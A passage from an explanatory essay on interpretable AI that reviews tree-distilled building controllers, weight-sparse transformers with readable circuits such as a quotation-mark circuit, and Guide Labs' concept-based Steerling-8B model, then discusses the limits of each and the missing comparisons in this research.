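Other trees for buildings are too large for anyone to read in full. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, copied a predictive controller into trees with 1,199 nodes for a simulated building in Pittsburgh and 3,291 nodes for the same building in Tucson. They call the trees fully interpretable, but they used a program to check them. For every leaf, the program worked out which room temperatures could lead there and checked that the leaf would warm a room that was too cold and cool one that was too warm. It found 88 faulty leaves in the Tucson tree and reset each to the middle of the comfort range.

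This check is exact for rooms outside the comfort range. For rooms inside it, An and colleagues used sampling, which gave a probability of about 95% that the room would stay comfortable.

The trees took 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 213 and 326 milliseconds for two earlier methods. Over a simulated January, they saved a total of 221 kWh in the two cities relative to the building's default controller, 37% more than the 162 kWh saved by the best earlier method. An and colleagues report 68.4% because they average the two cities' percentage increases, and the saving in Tucson, which was small under the earlier method, more than doubled.

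The trees were probably much larger than necessary. Performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, but the trees kept growing as the researchers added more examples. A tree fitted to 100 examples can have at most 100 leaves, whereas the final Tucson tree had 1,646.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each position in a text can use information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each unit connects to thousands of others and its role is hard to isolate.

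*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After every training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. The share it keeps shrinks during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that perform a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a pruning algorithm removed as many units as it could, by freezing each at its average value, while the rest still did the task well. The remaining units are called a circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

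One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron signals that there is a quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the position where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value produces a double mark, and a negative value produces a single one.

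Gao and colleagues explained three circuits in this way, and each took a researcher about a day of work. They had chosen tasks that looked simple.

Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list, and so needs two closing brackets instead of one. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. As with the DistShift tree, reading the mechanism exposed a failure that could be tested. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would be mistaken for a flat one, and the complete model did make this mistake, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

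Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. Even in their small models, circuits for harder tasks contained units that served several functions. The researchers also warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

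In a comment on leogao's forum post about the work (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

One possible way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to train one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In a test with four-layer models, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

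A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It tests OpenAI's coding model and a sparse model trained on simple stories, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models. This strengthens the evidence that sparse models have meaningful parts, but it does not reduce the compute they need or make them more capable.

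### A language model with named concepts

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has eight billion parameters and is therefore far larger than the sparse transformers. It makes a much smaller part of the model readable. A large transformer processes the text, and a concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, the score of each possible token is a simple sum:

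```
score of a token = sum of the concepts' contributions + a residual
```

Suppose the word "goal" receives 3.0 from the concept "football", 0.5 from "news report", 0.8 from an unnamed concept and 0.2 from the residual, for a total score of 4.5. If an engineer switches off "football", the score falls to exactly 1.5, and the engineer can calculate this without running the model again.

Guide Labs named the concepts by building a library of 33,732 labels and using a smaller model to attach them to the training text. Steerling-8B learned to activate the matching concepts for each passage. It also has unlabelled concepts for whatever the library misses. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model learned thousands of concepts nobody had taught it, including one for British spelling and one for broken text encoding.

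The concept layer seems to add modest overhead. It contains 4% of the parameters, and in experiments that varied the training computation more than a thousandfold, adding it caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs also had to label the text by running a model with 600 million parameters on about 11 billion passages.

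Guide Labs has used the concepts to change the model's behaviour. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how staff trace a harmful answer, such as instructions for an explosive device, to the concepts behind it and then suppress those concepts. The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but Guide Labs says that resemblance does not prove that a passage caused the output.

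An objection raised in a forum post about *Steerling-8B* is that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The score is a sum that includes every concept's contribution, which answers part of this objection. But a concept may carry more information than its name suggests, as in Guide Labs' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Switching that concept off would have the predicted effect on the score, but a reader who relied on its name would be wrong about what information the model had used.

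Guide Labs tested the names with people. Nine annotators looked at lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, and judged that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept and 17% did not. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well names fitted the words, giving the library's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that most of the names suit the labelled text, but it doesn't directly show that the matching concepts inside Steerling-8B mean the same thing.

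### How much of these language models a person can read

Neither kind of language model is simulatable in either of Lipton's senses. In a sparse transformer with ten million non-zero weights, about three-quarters of the internal values are zero at any moment, so a person working by hand could skip most of the multiplications. The remaining multiplications, roughly 2.5 million for each token of text, would take about a month at one per second without a break. Reading the whole model at nine connections a day, the pace for the quotation-mark circuit, would take about 3,000 years.

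These models offer something closer to decomposability, since some of their parts have a meaning that a person can state and check. In a sparse transformer, a person can follow a complete mechanism from input to output, but only for one narrow task at a time. In Steerling-8B, a person can see which concepts raised the score of any token, but not how the transformer computed which concepts applied. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the entire model is understandable.

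Someone who has read all five nodes of Costa's cart-pole tree knows that it contains no other rules. Understanding the quotation-mark circuit gives no such assurance, because it reveals almost nothing about what the same transformer does with other code.

### Missing failures and comparison groups

A team that tries a readable controller and gives up has little reason to publish, so these cases cannot show how often the approach works. Jia and colleagues' unsuccessful edit is a rare exception, published because it helped justify their new method. In nearly every case, the people who reported the benefits had also built the system, so they were unusually skilled at reading it and had an interest in its success.

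It is also hard to tell how much the readability itself contributed. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty controller, one group as a tree and the other as a neural network with the usual diagnostic tools, and compare how many faults each group fixed. The published comparisons instead measure energy use, speed, circuit size and benchmark scores. Meng and colleagues improved Pensieve after seeing the previous bitrate at the top of a tree, but simply ranking the network's inputs by influence might have given them the same idea.
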